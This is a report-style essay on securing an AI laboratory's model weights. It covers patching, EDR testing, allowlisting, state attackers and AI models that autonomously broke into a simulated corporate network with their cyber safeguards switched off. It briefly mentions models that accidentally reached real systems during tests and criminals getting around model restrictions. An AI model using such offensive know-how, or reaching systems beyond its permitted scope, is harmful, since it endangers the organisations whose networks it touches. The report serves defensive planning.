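Severity scores are becoming less useful for choosing which flaws to patch. By July, a team patching everything that scored 9 or more would have had about 3,700 flaws to fix, according to Cisco Talos (2026), and EPSS estimated a chance of exploitation below 5 per cent for 95 per cent of them. Only 32 had an estimated chance of at least 50 per cent, and 25 of those were already on KEV. The number of flaws tied at 9.8 will probably grow, too. Flaws found by AI are more likely to let an attacker run code remotely, according to Kovacs (2026), in *Google*, and such flaws tend to get very high scores.

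Nobody knows how long the flood will last. Linus Torvalds, who leads the development of Linux, saw signs in early November that it had peaked. Days later Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy security chief, warned that a "vulnerability tsunami" was a few months away and would leave too little time to patch critical infrastructure. Removing services is worthwhile in either case, because fewer patches then apply to the organisation.

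### Flaws that nobody has reported

Patching has no effect on a flaw that nobody has reported to the vendor. Attackers first used about 40 per cent of the flaws in Di Tizio and colleagues' data before those flaws became public. Even with the timing always in its favour, a company that installed every update immediately would have been open to 22 per cent of the campaigns. The most capable states keep stocks of unreported flaws, so fast patching protects least against the attackers who can do the most damage.

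AI discovery should shrink attackers' stocks of zero-days, since a flaw is no longer a zero-day once a defender's model finds it and the vendor fixes it. Only machines that get the update benefit. A patch also doesn't remove an intruder who got in before the team installed it, so when a vendor announces a flaw that attackers were already using, the team has to update its systems and search them for signs of a break-in.

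## Hardening and monitoring computers

An intruder who gets past sign-in checks and patches usually starts on one employee's computer, with that employee's access. An organisation can limit what the intruder does next by removing administrator rights and risky features, allowing only approved programs to run, or installing endpoint detection and response (EDR) software. EDR records activity on each computer, flags suspicious behaviour and lets defenders intervene.

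### Administrator rights and risky features

An administrator account can install software for everyone on the machine, change its security settings and switch off its protection. Malware running under an ordinary account can't do any of that until the attacker gains more privileges, for example by exploiting a second flaw, as the Austrian testing institute AV-Comparatives (2025) explains in its test of EDR products. That extra step takes time and gives the defender another chance to notice the attack.

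Removing administrator rights also protects the other two measures. *An Empirical Assessment of Endpoint Security Systems Against Advanced Persistent Threats* (Karantzas and Patsakis, 2021) found that an attacker needs administrator rights to blind the sensors that EDR places deepest in Windows.

It doesn't protect anything the employee can already open. Malware on a researcher's laptop can read that researcher's email and code without any special rights.

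Risky features are the parts of ordinary software that let a document or web page run code, such as Office macros. Few employees need them, so an organisation can switch them off without having to recognise any particular attack. One product that Karantzas and Patsakis tested, from Minerva Labs, blocked two of their four attacks by refusing to open two rarely used file types from folders the user can write to, whether or not the file was harmful.

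The running cost is mostly help-desk time. If each of 2,000 employees needs an administrator's help twice a year, and each request takes half an hour of staff time at $100 an hour, the cost is $200,000 a year, or $100 per employee. A catalogue of pre-approved software that employees can install themselves would eliminate most of this cost.

### Letting only approved programs run

Application allowlisting lets a computer run only the programs that a set of rules allows, whereas antivirus software lets everything run except the programs it detects as harmful. The rules can identify a program by its fingerprint (a number calculated from the file's contents), by its publisher's digital signature or by the folder it sits in. Fingerprint rules are the strictest, but every update to a program changes its fingerprint. Folder rules need the least upkeep, but they only work if users can't put files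 in the approved folders, which is another reason to remove administrator rights first.

Allowlisting is strong against ordinary malware because it blocks any program that isn't on an approved list, so the defender doesn't have to recognise the malware. Criminals constantly repackage their malware to avoid detection, but the new versions aren't on the list either. Detecting malware seems to be getting harder. Picus, which sells simulated attacks, found that its customers' defences stopped 50 per cent of simulated malware downloads in 2026, down 21 percentage points in two years, according to SecurityBrief.

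Good antivirus products do much better than that in laboratory tests. In AV-Comparatives' *Independent Testing Shows Which Business Security Products Actually Hold Up* (2026), the best three of 16 products each stopped all but one of 400 live cases (99.8 per cent). Settings and upkeep probably explain some of the gap, though the tests also differ. Allowlisting would therefore add most at a firm that runs its antivirus badly, but such a firm is unlikely to maintain an allowlist well either.

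Upkeep is the main cost, and it depends on how often people need new software. The figures below are illustrative and assume that for each request, a reviewer spends 15 minutes and the employee loses half an hour of work. They value the time of office staff and reviewers at $100 an hour and that of researchers at $150.

| | 1,600 office staff | 400 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Requests per person per year | 4 | 96 |
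| Reviewers' time | $160,000 | $960,000 |
| Lost work | $320,000 | $2,880,000 |
| Total per year | $480,000 | $3,840,000 |
| Per person | $300 | $9,600 |

The researchers are a fifth of the staff but account for nearly nine-tenths of the cost, and the laboratory gets less protection for the money. Researchers write programs all day, and none of these are on the list of approved programs when they are written. They also need tools such as Python, which run any script they are given. Approving Python therefore in effect approves every Python script, including an attacker's, unless the organisation also controls scripts.

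AV-Comparatives reached a similar view of "Zero Trust" features, as security products often label the refusal to run anything unvetted. It found that they suit tightly controlled machines such as kiosks, but often cause more disruption than benefit on ordinary business computers. For those computers, it suggests using protections already built into Windows, which can, for example, stop unknown programs from changing files in chosen folders. A single-purpose server is much more like a kiosk than a researcher's laptop is, so a laboratory can allowlist its servers with far less disruption than its workstations.

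Attackers can get round an allowlist by using only what is on it. Windows includes many Microsoft-signed programs and scripts that can download files, run code or change settings. Security people call misusing them "living off the land". Karantzas and Patsakis describe attacks in which the victim opens a harmless program, which then carries out the attacker's instructions in memory and leaves no malicious file on the disk. An organisation can block the built-in tools it doesn't need, as ASD now requires at Level Two, but its administrators will still need others.

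An attacker with an administrator's sign-in may not need malware. In March 2026, Iranian-linked hackers broke into the medical device maker Stryker and triggered factory resets on more than 200,000 company devices in 79 countries. A factory reset is an ordinary management command, so an allowlist on those devices would probably not have stopped the resets.

### How EDR works

EDR has four stages:

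1. A program on each computer, called an agent, records events such as programs starting, files changing and network connections opening.
2. The agent sends the records to a central database.
3. Rules, and increasingly machine learning, look for suspicious combinations of events. A Word document that downloads a program and starts it is one example.
4. The system blocks the activity or raises an alert, with a priority, for a person to investigate. That person can cut the computer off from the network while the investigation goes on.

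EDR differs from older antivirus software because it links events. *Decoding the MITRE Engenuity ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluation* (Shen, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes an attack that began with a remote sign-in using stolen credentials, which could have looked normal. Only half of the 22 products blocked the attack when the intruder downloaded and ran an unknown program. Most of the others blocked it only when the program began collecting information about the system.

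Products need this caution because administrators and programmers routinely do unusual things, and blocking all of them would stop work. Products therefore leave many doubtful cases to people. Karantzas and Patsakis tried their four attacks on Trend Micro's product, and all four succeeded. The product raised three alerts, but they were generic and low-priority, so a busy security team would probably never have opened them.

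Staffing round-the-clock monitoring costs much more than the software. List prices in the 2025 AV-Comparatives test ranged from $80 to $475 per computer over five years, so software for 2,000 computers would cost between $32,000 and $190,000 a year. Keeping one analyst on duty day and night takes about 8,700 hours a year, which is the working time of five people. At $200,000 each, they would cost $1 million a year.

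One analyst may not be enough. If each of the 2,000 computers raises one false alert a month and each alert takes 15 minutes to dismiss, false alerts take up almost 17 hours of work every day. An organisation can tune the rules to reduce false alerts, or pay the vendor's analysts to monitor the computers, which is usually cheaper for a small firm.

An organisation that buys EDR and doesn't read the alerts still gets the automatic blocking, but almost nothing else except records that will help investigators after a theft. Endpoint monitoring did fairly well in Marsh's claims data, but *Evidence-based cybersecurity policy?* found no evidence favouring a particular type or product.

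### What the tests found

Karantzas and Patsakis launched 112 attacks in 2021 against most of the leading EDR products and a few simpler ones. More than half succeeded, most without triggering an alert. The test was deliberately hard, because the researchers made their attacks look as harmless as possible and ran the products without the firewalls and email filters that a company would also have.

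The products have improved since, partly because of that study. SentinelOne's product missed three of the four attacks at first and none after an update. Microsoft's went from missing one to stopping or detecting all four, but after the researchers slightly changed one attack, it got through unnoticed again. Vendors can fix their response to a known attack faster than to the next variation, so test results start to go out of date as soon as attackers change their tools.

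MITRE, the non-profit behind ATT&CK, runs the best-known public tests. It copies the behaviour of real hacking groups and publishes the results without ranking the products. Shen and colleagues analysed the rounds up to 2022. In the last of these, MITRE tried nine attacks on products set to block:

| Kind of attack | Share of products that blocked it |
|---|---|
| Two that opened with a malicious document or a stolen sign-in | 95.5% each |
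| One that changed settings so as to survive a restart | 72.7% |
| Two that imitated a system administrator | 54.5% and 68.2% |
| One on a Linux computer | 52.9% |

Products blocked the other three attacks 82 to 91 per cent of the time. The attacks with low block rates matter most to an AI laboratory, because its servers mostly run Linux and anyone after the weights will want to look like an administrator. The Linux figure also overstates protection, because it leaves out five products that had no Linux version. Counting those as failures, 9 of 22 products (41 per cent) stopped the attack.

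Vendors often advertise perfect scores in these tests. CrowdStrike claimed 100 per cent coverage of the 20 steps in the 2020 round. Shen and colleagues point out that those steps contained 174 smaller ones, and that CrowdStrike's product raised alarms for 64 of them (37 per cent), recorded 88 without raising an alarm and missed 22.

One alert can be enough to stop a whole attack if somebody acts on it. AV-Comparatives tests for this by running each attack until the product stops it. In 2025 it tested 12 products against 50 attacks, each with three phases: getting a foothold, spreading through the network, and reaching the target data. The products automatically stopped between 74 and 100 per cent of attacks in the first phase. By the end of the second, ten products had stopped all of them and the other two had stopped 94 per cent, and no attack ran to the end against any product.

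Blocking an attack in the third phase can still be too late, and AV-Comparatives counts it as 75 per cent of the cost of a full breach. The loss might be smaller for model weights, since copying terabytes takes time, but the attacker would probably already have copied a short document about a training method.

Price was a poor guide to quality in that test. The product that stopped every attack in the first phase cost $100 per computer over five years, while one that cost $300 stopped the fewest attacks. Two of the 12 products failed, and their makers chose to stay anonymous. AV-Comparatives' *Toughest Test Yet* (2026) reports that 11 of 14 products passed that year's edition.

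MITRE's latest evaluation round imitated the criminal group Scattered Spider and the Chinese state group Mustang Panda (MITRE, 2025). Sophos reports that its product raised useful alerts for every step, while ESET puts its own detection score at 66.67 per cent. However, *MITRE ATT&CK Evaluations Return*, from the US research firm Forrester, notes that the Sophos product generated hundreds of alerts where ESET's generated a handful, and that it was one of three products that blocked harmless activity. Many of the Sophos alerts had medium or low priority and might not appear on an analyst's screen, but a small team could still easily be safer with ESET's result.

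MITRE had also planned a test in which the attacker changed the trust settings of a company's sign-in system. It dropped the test because the attack was too difficult to distinguish from an administrator's normal work.

These tests use products that vendors have prepared for the occasion, and that may be why live networks do worse. Picus ran more than 338 million simulated attacks on its customers' working systems between January and June 2026, according to ThreatCluster's *Picus Research Reveals Gaps in Post-Compromise Cyber Defense Effectiveness* (2026). Underhill (2026), in *Picus Blue Report Reveals Persistent Detection Gaps*, reports these results:

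- The customers' defences prevented 69 per cent of the attacks.
- They recorded 58 per cent.
- They raised an alert for 14 per cent.
- Once the simulated attacker had signed in, they blocked only 37 per cent of its actions.

About three-quarters of the recorded attacks produced no alert. The defences blocked only about 10 per cent of the quietest actions and 7 per cent of attempts to send data out. The 7 per cent figure is up from 3 per cent in the 2025 report, which Help Net Security's *Weak alerting and slipping prevention raise risk levels for CISOs* summarises. Picus profits when companies worry about such gaps, and its results cover all of a customer's defences, not just EDR. Some defences may ignore a simulation because it does no harm. Even so, the gap between recording and alerting fits what Shen and colleagues found in MITRE's data.

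Buyers of threat detection products have less independent evidence than they did a few years ago. MITRE's test had 30 participants in 2023, 19 in 2024 and 11 in 2025 (Poireault, *Major Cyber Threat Detection Vendors Turn to New UK Testing Program*, 2026). Microsoft, Palo Alto Networks and SentinelOne withdrew from the 2025 round, saying it took too many resources (SecurityWeek, *MITRE Posts Results of 2025 ATT&CK Enterprise Evaluations*, 2025). The British firm SE Labs has started a rival test that also imitates state groups. It expects to publish results in January 2027, so an organisation whose contract is up for renewal may want to wait for them.

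### Switching EDR off, or going round it

Ransomware crews commonly try to disable EDR before they encrypt anything, and criminals sell tools for doing so. AV-Comparatives lets its simulated attackers tamper with security software in the second phase. The most thorough methods need administrator rights, so EDR is much easier to remove at a firm where all staff have those rights. A security team should also treat a computer that stops reporting as possibly under attack, because a disabled agent can't send alerts.

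Some attackers never touch a computer that has an EDR agent. Most routers and VPN devices don't let their owners install one. Firmware, the built-in code that starts a machine, runs before EDR does, and EDR largely can't monitor it. The gap is serious even against criminals, since most of the ransomware attacks that At-Bay traced in 2025 came through VPNs. EDR has a chance to catch those intruders only when they move to an ordinary computer.

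Employees' own phones and contractors' laptops are another gap. MITRE included unmanaged devices like these in its 2025 round, and Forrester called them a blind spot for many of the products. An organisation can close the gap fairly cheaply by blocking devices without an agent from connecting to anything important.

### Locked-down devices or more monitoring

Suppose a laboratory already has EDR on all 2,000 computers, pays the vendor's analysts to watch it, and has another $1 million a year to spend. It could keep one of its own analysts on duty around the clock, or it could give a second, locked-down laptop to each of the 100 employees who administer systems or can reach the weights. They would use this laptop only for that work, would have no administrator rights on it, and could run only a few approved programs. It would have no email or general web browsing, and research code would run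 elsewhere.

| Locked-down laptops for 100 people | Cost per year |
|---|---|
| Laptops at $1,500, replaced every three years | $50,000 |
| One engineer to maintain them | $200,000 |
| One hour of lost work per person per week, for 46 weeks at $150 | $690,000 |
| Total | $940,000 |

The costs are close, but the two purchases protect against different attackers. Against OC2, the analyst is usually the better buy. These criminals will attack any of the 2,000 computers, and most use tools that set off alerts, so an analyst who is awake to respond can stop an intrusion before it spreads. The laptops don't protect the other 1,900 people, whose files a ransomware gang would also encrypt.

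An OC3 group can spend months on one victim, buying the same EDR product and practising until its tools raise no alert. Karantzas and Patsakis did roughly that with a team of two. The extra analyst would then have no alerts to investigate. A locked-down laptop is harder to rehearse against because its protection doesn't depend on recognising the attack. It has no email or web browsing, which removes most of the usual ways to deliver one. A laboratory mainly worried about theft of its weights should therefore buy the laptops first, starting with the few people who have the most access.

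The locked-down laptops are also a better defense against OC4 attackers than the analyst is, though no public test has measured either against a real state operation. They could force an intelligence service to use a zero-day, tamper with the hardware or recruit one of the 100 people who use them. An insider can still misuse a locked-down laptop because its approved programs can access the weights.

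## What changes when the attacker is a state

Most of the controls described so far work partly because a criminal gang that can't get into one firm will usually try another. An intelligence service that wants a particular laboratory's weights has few other places to get them. It can keep trying for years, using tools it built for earlier operations and methods that would send a criminal to prison.

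### Trying until something works

If a defence stops 99 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, its chance of stopping 100 in a row is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent. The attacker therefore has about a 63 per cent chance of getting through at least once. That chance passes 50 per cent at 69 attempts. To keep it below 5 per cent over 100 attempts, the defence would have to stop about 99.95 per cent of them.

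Criminals who make 100 attempts usually spread them across many firms. If they try 100 firms once each, every firm has a 1 per cent chance of a break-in. A state that makes all 100 attempts on one firm has a 63 per cent chance of breaking in at least once, even though that firm has the same control as the others.

Real attempts are rarely independent. A hardware key defeats the hundredth fake login page just as it defeated the first, so repeating that method is useless. An attacker who learns from each failure does better than the calculation suggests, and so does a defender who notices the failures. If each failed attempt has a 5 per cent chance of alerting a security team that then shuts the campaign down, the attacker's chance of getting in falls from 63 per cent to about 17 per cent. A gang would normally stop once its campaign was shut down, but a state can start again with new servers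 and a new method. Five such campaigns would have about a 60 per cent chance of at least one success.

The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by a US panel of officials and industry experts, describes Storm-0558, a Chinese group that researchers have tracked for more than 20 years. Security companies link the group to Operation Aurora, which hit Google and more than two dozen other companies in 2009, and to the 2011 theft of the secret keys behind RSA's SecurID sign-in codes, which tens of millions of people used. In 2023 it used a stolen Microsoft key to break into email accounts.

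### Tools that are already paid for

In RAND's example, an exploit for the Chrome browser might cost $500,000 to buy or develop, but an attack costs less than that for a state that already has the exploit and can use it many times.

Once a state has an exploit, the main cost of using it again is the risk of losing it, because a victim who detects it can report the flaw to the vendor. If each use has, for illustration, a 2 per cent chance of exposing a $500,000 exploit, one more use costs the state $10,000 on average. If better monitoring raises that chance to, say, 20 per cent, one more use costs $100,000. Defenders can therefore make attacks more expensive even after the state has paid for its tools.

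States spend so much on cyber operations that one exploit is a minor expense. RAND cites a US defence budget of at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020, and estimates of $400 million to $800 million for North Korea. It also cites press reports that US spy agencies planned to place millions of physical and digital "implants" in other people's equipment. An implant placed for one operation may give the agency a way in for the next.

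Different groups working for one state can also share tools. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026), Google's yearly review of zero-days, reports that Chinese espionage groups seem increasingly good at sharing exploits. In one 2025 campaign, Chinese-linked hackers targeted technology companies' intellectual property, which may have included source code. Source code could help them find new flaws in those companies' products, which they could then use in many more break-ins.

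### Stockpiles of zero-days

Charrier and colleagues counted 90 zero-days attackers used in 2025, up from 78 in 2024 but down from 100 in 2023. Google could say who was behind 42 of the 90, according to The Record's *Google says 90 zero-days exploited in 2025 as commercial vendor activity grows*.

| Who used the flaw | Zero-days in 2025 |
|---|---|
| Commercial surveillance vendors and their customers | 18 |
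| State espionage groups | 15 |
| Criminals after money | 9 |
| Unknown | 48 |

Six of the 33 flaws in the first two rows are only "likely" attributions, according to SecurityWeek. Surveillance vendors sell spyware mostly to government agencies, so states or their suppliers probably account for nearly four-fifths of the flaws with a known user. 2025 was the first year in which vendors accounted for more flaws than state groups did, which means a government without skilled hackers can now buy much of the capability it lacks. Chinese groups used at least 10 of the 15 flaws attributed to state groups.

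Criminals use zero-days when they can spread the cost over many victims. In August 2025 a group using the name of the CL0P extortion gang began exploiting flaws in Oracle's business software, weeks before Oracle had a patch, and later sent extortion emails to executives at numerous organisations. Chris Canal, who runs a company that tests AI models, told Axios in *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* that a single zero-day can cost $50,000 to $100,000 and that the Russian and North Korean governments bid prices up. A gang with a 10 per cent chance of a $500,000 ransom would lose money on average by spending $100,000 to attack one firm, but a state may spend that much to read one person's messages.

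The count includes only zero-days that someone detected. In 2017 RAND researchers examined more than 200 zero-day exploits and estimated that they last 6.9 years on average before the flaw becomes public. They also estimated that outsiders find about 5.7 per cent of a given stock within a year, so a state holding 20 would lose roughly one a year. AI models found thousands of serious flaws within weeks this year, so stocks are probably shrinking faster now than RAND estimated in 2017.

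Operation Triangulation is a good public example of what an attacker with a stockpile of zero-days can do. In June 2023 the Russian security company Kaspersky announced that someone had infected its employees' iPhones. The attack began with an invisible iMessage carrying a malicious attachment, which ran without the user touching anything. The attackers chained four zero-days, one of which used an undocumented feature of Apple's chips to bypass the phone's memory protection. The oldest traces of infection dated from 2019. Kaspersky did not say who was responsible, but Russia's security service blamed the US National Security Agency and accused Apple of helping, which Apple denied.

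An iPhone already has much of the protection of the locked-down laptops in the previous section. Its user has no administrator rights, and it normally runs only software that Apple has approved. Quick updates couldn't fix flaws that Apple didn't know about, and MFA didn't help because the attackers never signed in. Kaspersky discovered the attack when it noticed odd traffic on its Wi-Fi network for phones. Apple's optional Lockdown Mode, which blocks most kinds of message attachment, would probably have blocked that route on newer phones. For a laboratory, the cheapest defence is to keep phones away from anything that can reach the weights.

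### Getting in through a supplier

In 2020 hackers from Russia's foreign intelligence service, the SVR, hid malicious code in updates to Orion, network management software from the US company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the infected updates, but the hackers broke further into the networks of only about 100 companies and nine US federal agencies. A ransomware gang would have had reason to attack thousands of the customers, but the SVR wanted only a few, and leaving the rest alone helped it stay hidden for about nine months.

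Several baseline controls worked as designed and still let the code in. Customers who patched promptly got the infected update sooner, and waiting a month to test it wouldn't have helped because nobody discovered the code until December. SolarWinds had signed the update, so an allowlist that trusted the publisher would have approved it. The code lay dormant for up to two weeks after installation and checked for security tools before doing anything, which made it hard for EDR to catch.

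A plain firewall rule would have mattered more. The US cyber agency CISA told a senator in 2021 that blocking Orion servers from connecting out to the internet would have neutralised the malware, and that it had seen this work on some networks. The block costs little because a server that manages an internal network seldom needs to reach the whole internet. The security company FireEye uncovered the operation after a simple alert about a new device led its staff to question why an employee's account had a second phone registered for MFA. The intruders had registered it.

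### Stealing the secrets behind sign-in

Online services verify a session token by checking that the identity provider signed it with its private key. An attacker who steals that key can make tokens for any user it covers, without a password or second factor.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Storm-0558 used a stolen Microsoft key in May and June 2023 to get into the mailboxes of more than 500 people at 22 organisations, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021, but delayed doing so. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw made it work for organisations too. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about the theft, including a spy on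 its staff and a quantum computer able to break its encryption. By the time of the review, it didn't know how or when Storm-0558 had got the key.

The victims' own MFA and patching made no difference because Microsoft held the key and the forged tokens skipped sign-in. The Board called the intrusion preventable because other cloud providers had controls that Microsoft lacked. Retiring the key on time would have removed it from use two years before the attack.

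One customer, the State Department, had a control that worked. It had paid extra for a log that records access to individual emails, and its security team had written a rule to search the log for anomalies. The rule had raised false alarms before, and normal activity could have triggered the alerts on 16 June 2023, but the team investigated them and contacted Microsoft the same day. Microsoft found the other 21 organisations only after that. The Board recommended that cloud providers include this kind of logging at no extra charge. A buyer can insist on this in a contract, but the log is useful only if somebody reads the alerts.

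### People, buildings and police

A state can send people as well as malware. In April 2018 Dutch officers caught four men from Russia's military intelligence service in a car parked beside the headquarters of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons in The Hague. The boot held equipment for breaking into Wi-Fi networks. The men had diplomatic passports, so the Dutch sent them home. None of the baseline lists covers attacks from the car park, but one control they include, hardware keys, would probably have helped. If staff need a key to use anything on the network, a stolen Wi-Fi password is much less useful.

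A state may find it simpler to recruit an employee than to break in. In 2022 a US jury convicted a former Twitter manager of acting as an agent of Saudi Arabia, which had paid him for information about users. Patches and sign-in checks don't stop someone who has legitimate access.

A thief who steals data for money has to sell it or collect a ransom, which gives the police a trail to follow. The Chinese group Salt Typhoon didn't need to do either. By the end of 2024, the White House had counted at least nine US telecoms companies that the group had broken into. It collected records of who called whom and reached the systems that carry out court-ordered wiretaps, both of which are valuable to an intelligence service but hard for a gang to sell safely. The US government sanctioned a Chinese company over the intrusions in January 2025, and the FBI later offered up to $10 million for information.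 Neither measure puts hackers at risk while they stay in China, but those who travel can be arrested. In July 2025, Italian police arrested a Chinese man in Milan who was accused in another state hacking case.

North Korea is the main state that hacks for money, which it uses to fund the government. The FBI blamed its hackers for taking about $1.5 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit in February 2025. They seek profit as a criminal gang would, but with little fear of the police at home. A firm that holds a lot of money therefore faces a state attacker even if it has no secrets.

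Of the 38 attack routes RAND lists, eight are probably feasible only for the state tiers. Criminals or insiders can also take most of the other 30, though a state can usually use more people and be more patient. Baseline lists concentrate on the 15 routes in RAND's four familiar digital categories. Another 18 involve unusual access to data or networks, physical intrusion, suppliers or human intelligence, and RAND's experts disagreed widely about how feasible those are.

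RAND also assumed that the thief is a foreign state working in secret. A company would find it much harder to defend itself against its own government's intelligence services, since officials can enter its offices or order its suppliers to cooperate.

### What the basics still buy

Many state intrusions are much less sophisticated than Operation Triangulation. Salt Typhoon got into routers through stolen passwords and flaws that had patches, including one from 2018. In August 2025, US and allied agencies published a joint warning about the group and related hackers, and said they had seen no use of zero-days. At one telecoms company, a single administrator account without MFA controlled more than 100,000 routers. MFA on that account and prompt patching would have closed some of the group's easiest ways in. These controls might not have removed the group once it was inside, since Cisco found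 that the intruders had kept access to one network for more than three years.

The SVR has used simple methods too. About 30 per cent of the victims that CISA linked to the 2020 operation had no direct connection to SolarWinds, and the hackers reached some of them by guessing passwords. In January 2024 Microsoft disclosed that the SVR had guessed the password of an old test account without MFA and used it to reach executives' email. The Cyber Safety Review Board notes that the intruders also got into source code and internal systems. The SVR could corrupt a supplier's updates but still guessed passwords, presumably because that risked nothing valuable. Most of the targeted campaigns that Di Tizio and colleagues studied also relied on methods other than software flaws.

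Good basic security removes those easy options, so the state must use something it would rather save, and each use gives the defender another chance to discover it. Charrier and colleagues found some evidence that hardening makes attacks harder. Browsers accounted for less than 10 per cent of the zero-days used in 2025, well below their share in 2021 and 2022, and several attacks on phones needed three or more flaws to reach one goal. Google's researchers caution that attackers have also become better at hiding, so part of the fall may be due to attacks that nobody detected.

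Attackers have moved to equipment that is harder to monitor. Just over half of the zero-days that Google attributed to state espionage groups targeted security products and network edge devices, such as routers and VPN equipment. Most of this equipment can't run EDR. Fourteen of the 90 zero-days affected edge devices, and Charrier and colleagues think the true number is higher because victims are so unlikely to notice these attacks. If a laboratory expects a state to attack it, removing one of these devices is probably more useful than adding another detection product to its laptops.

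Making an attack harder also helps when a state has a choice of victims. If several companies have models of similar ability, the state may target the one that is easiest to steal from. This is less help to a company with a clear lead, because nobody else has what the state wants.

### How AI is moving the boundary

RAND defined its tiers by people, time and money, and AI is weakening the link between these resources and skill. The best recent measurement comes from the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026). Zero Energy is a simulated network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. The institute spent five months designing, building and securing it with the security firm SpecterOps, and the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reviewed the design. It has stronger controls than the institute's earlier test networks and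 no planted way in.

Constantin (2026), in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, gives the results for three OpenAI models:

| Model | Completed runs that succeeded | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The models worked without human help, formed and tested hypotheses, and built their own tools. Twelve successes in 12 runs still leave some doubt about the exact rate, because a model that succeeded 80 per cent of the time would have about a 1 in 15 chance of the same result. The change since the spring is much larger than that uncertainty. According to the AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's small, weakly defended network in April, and it did so in 3 of 10 attempts.

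A median run would fit RAND's OC1 budget of $1,000 nearly six times over. That doesn't make every hobbyist the equal of an intelligence service, and the conditions of the test explain much of the difference. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) sets them out:

- The institute switched off the models' cyber safeguards, which a member of the public would have to get past.
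- The network had automated defences but no security team to respond to them.
- A configuration mistake gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute intended, much as if an attacker already had a foothold. They had no passwords or other credentials.
- The network was smaller than most companies' and had no cloud systems or real users.

The smaller size could make the task easier or harder, since it leaves less to explore but also fewer ways in. The institute regards the result as a lower bound on what the models can do. The lack of a security team matters most to a buyer, because the models had time to experiment, and a half-failed experiment on a real network may set off an alert. A median-length run that began at 6 p.m. would end at about 9:30 the next morning, so a laboratory that reads its alerts only in office hours might find out too late.

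Other tests suggest that the most advanced hacking remains difficult even for these models. The security firm Irregular tests whether models can find zero-days in real software and hardware. In its *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, the success rate on "hard" challenges rose from 17 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39 per cent for GPT-6 Astra, but neither model solved any "elite" challenge.

Access is the other barrier for criminals. OpenAI rates both Astra models "Critical" for cyber security, which by its definition means a model can find and exploit zero-days in many hardened real-world systems without human help, or plan and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from a general goal. Few people outside government would have met that description a few years ago. OpenAI therefore gives the version of GPT-6.2 Astra with fewer restrictions only to approved security users. A criminal has to get around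 the public version's restrictions, steal someone's access or wait for a comparable open-weight model, which anyone can download. That wait may be short, because the AI Security Institute found in 2025 that open-weight models were 6 to 10 months behind the frontier in hacking, and later tests found a narrower gap. But it warned that those tests don't predict how soon open-weight models will match the leap that began with Mythos Preview.

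Criminals and state groups already use cheaper tools. *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reports that the NCSC has seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Many involve agent software written for red teams, which attackers run on cheap open models or on better ones through illegally resold access. The most prominent tool, Artex, was reportedly used in a break-in at the European Commission in October, and the FBI has warned that both criminals and state-backed groups use it.

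The NCSC thinks good basic security would prevent nearly everything it has seen. AI attack tools search faster and more thoroughly than people do, but they exploit old weaknesses, such as a forgotten key or an unprotected interface. They are also noisy and so easy to detect, though the agency warns that later versions may be stealthier. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that AI models which accidentally reached real systems during tests this summer also got in mostly by basic means, such as reusing exposed credentials.

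The NCSC's view and the Zero Energy result are compatible. The agency describes the attacks that ordinary organisations face now, which exploit missing basic controls. The institute tested a network that followed many good practices but had nobody monitoring it, against models that criminals can't yet use freely. A laboratory should plan for the second kind of attack, because the controls against it take years to build and the tools will probably spread in months.

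AI hasn't made the state tiers meaningless, however. It makes some of a state's advantages cheap and leaves others almost untouched:

| A state's advantage | What AI offers a criminal |
|---|---|
| Persistence | A great deal: $10,000, the OC2 budget, would pay for about 60 median runs against Zero Energy |
| Zero-days | Some, and growing, though models fail at the hardest targets |
| Access built up over years | Very little, though AI can search suppliers' software for flaws |
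| Agents, break-ins and intercepted communications | Help with impersonating people by phone or email, but nobody on the ground |
| Protection from arrest | Nothing |

The first row extends the persistence calculation to the lower tiers. When each attempt needed a skilled person's time, only a state could afford 100 serious attempts on one company. At $168 each, they would cost $16,800, a small fraction of an OC3 group's $1 million budget. A firm that chose its controls assuming criminals give up and go elsewhere now has to ask whether they still do.

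## Cutting the copies of the weights and the people who can reach them

An attacker who can make 100 serious attempts to steal the weights can spread those attempts over every copy and every employee who can open the file. Deleting a copy or withdrawing an access right is often the cheapest protection available because it needs little new equipment. It works against every tier, from a hobbyist scanning for exposed cloud storage to an intelligence service with a stock of zero-days.

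Deletion also makes the other controls cheaper. The locked-down laptops in the section on hardening computers cost an estimated $940,000 a year for 100 people and about $350,000 for 20. RAND calls gathering the weights on a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls, and expects it from SL2 upwards.

### Fifty machines or five

Suppose 50 machines hold the weights, and each has a 1 per cent chance of being breached in a given year. The chance that at least one is breached is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39 per cent. With five machines, it is about 5 per cent. A thief needs only one copy, so cutting the number of machines from 50 to five removes about seven-eighths of the laboratory's risk without making any machine more secure.

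The calculation assumes that the break-ins are independent, so that losing one machine doesn't change the odds for the others. But machines in one organisation often share administrators, software and suppliers. If the only danger were a single stolen administrator account that opened every machine, going from 50 machines to five would leave the risk at 1 per cent. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, one event that defeats several defences at once. Usually the risk comes from a mixture of shared and separate causes. If half of each machine's risk comes from a shared account and half from its own faults, going from 50 machines to five cuts the total risk from about 23 per cent to 3 per cent.

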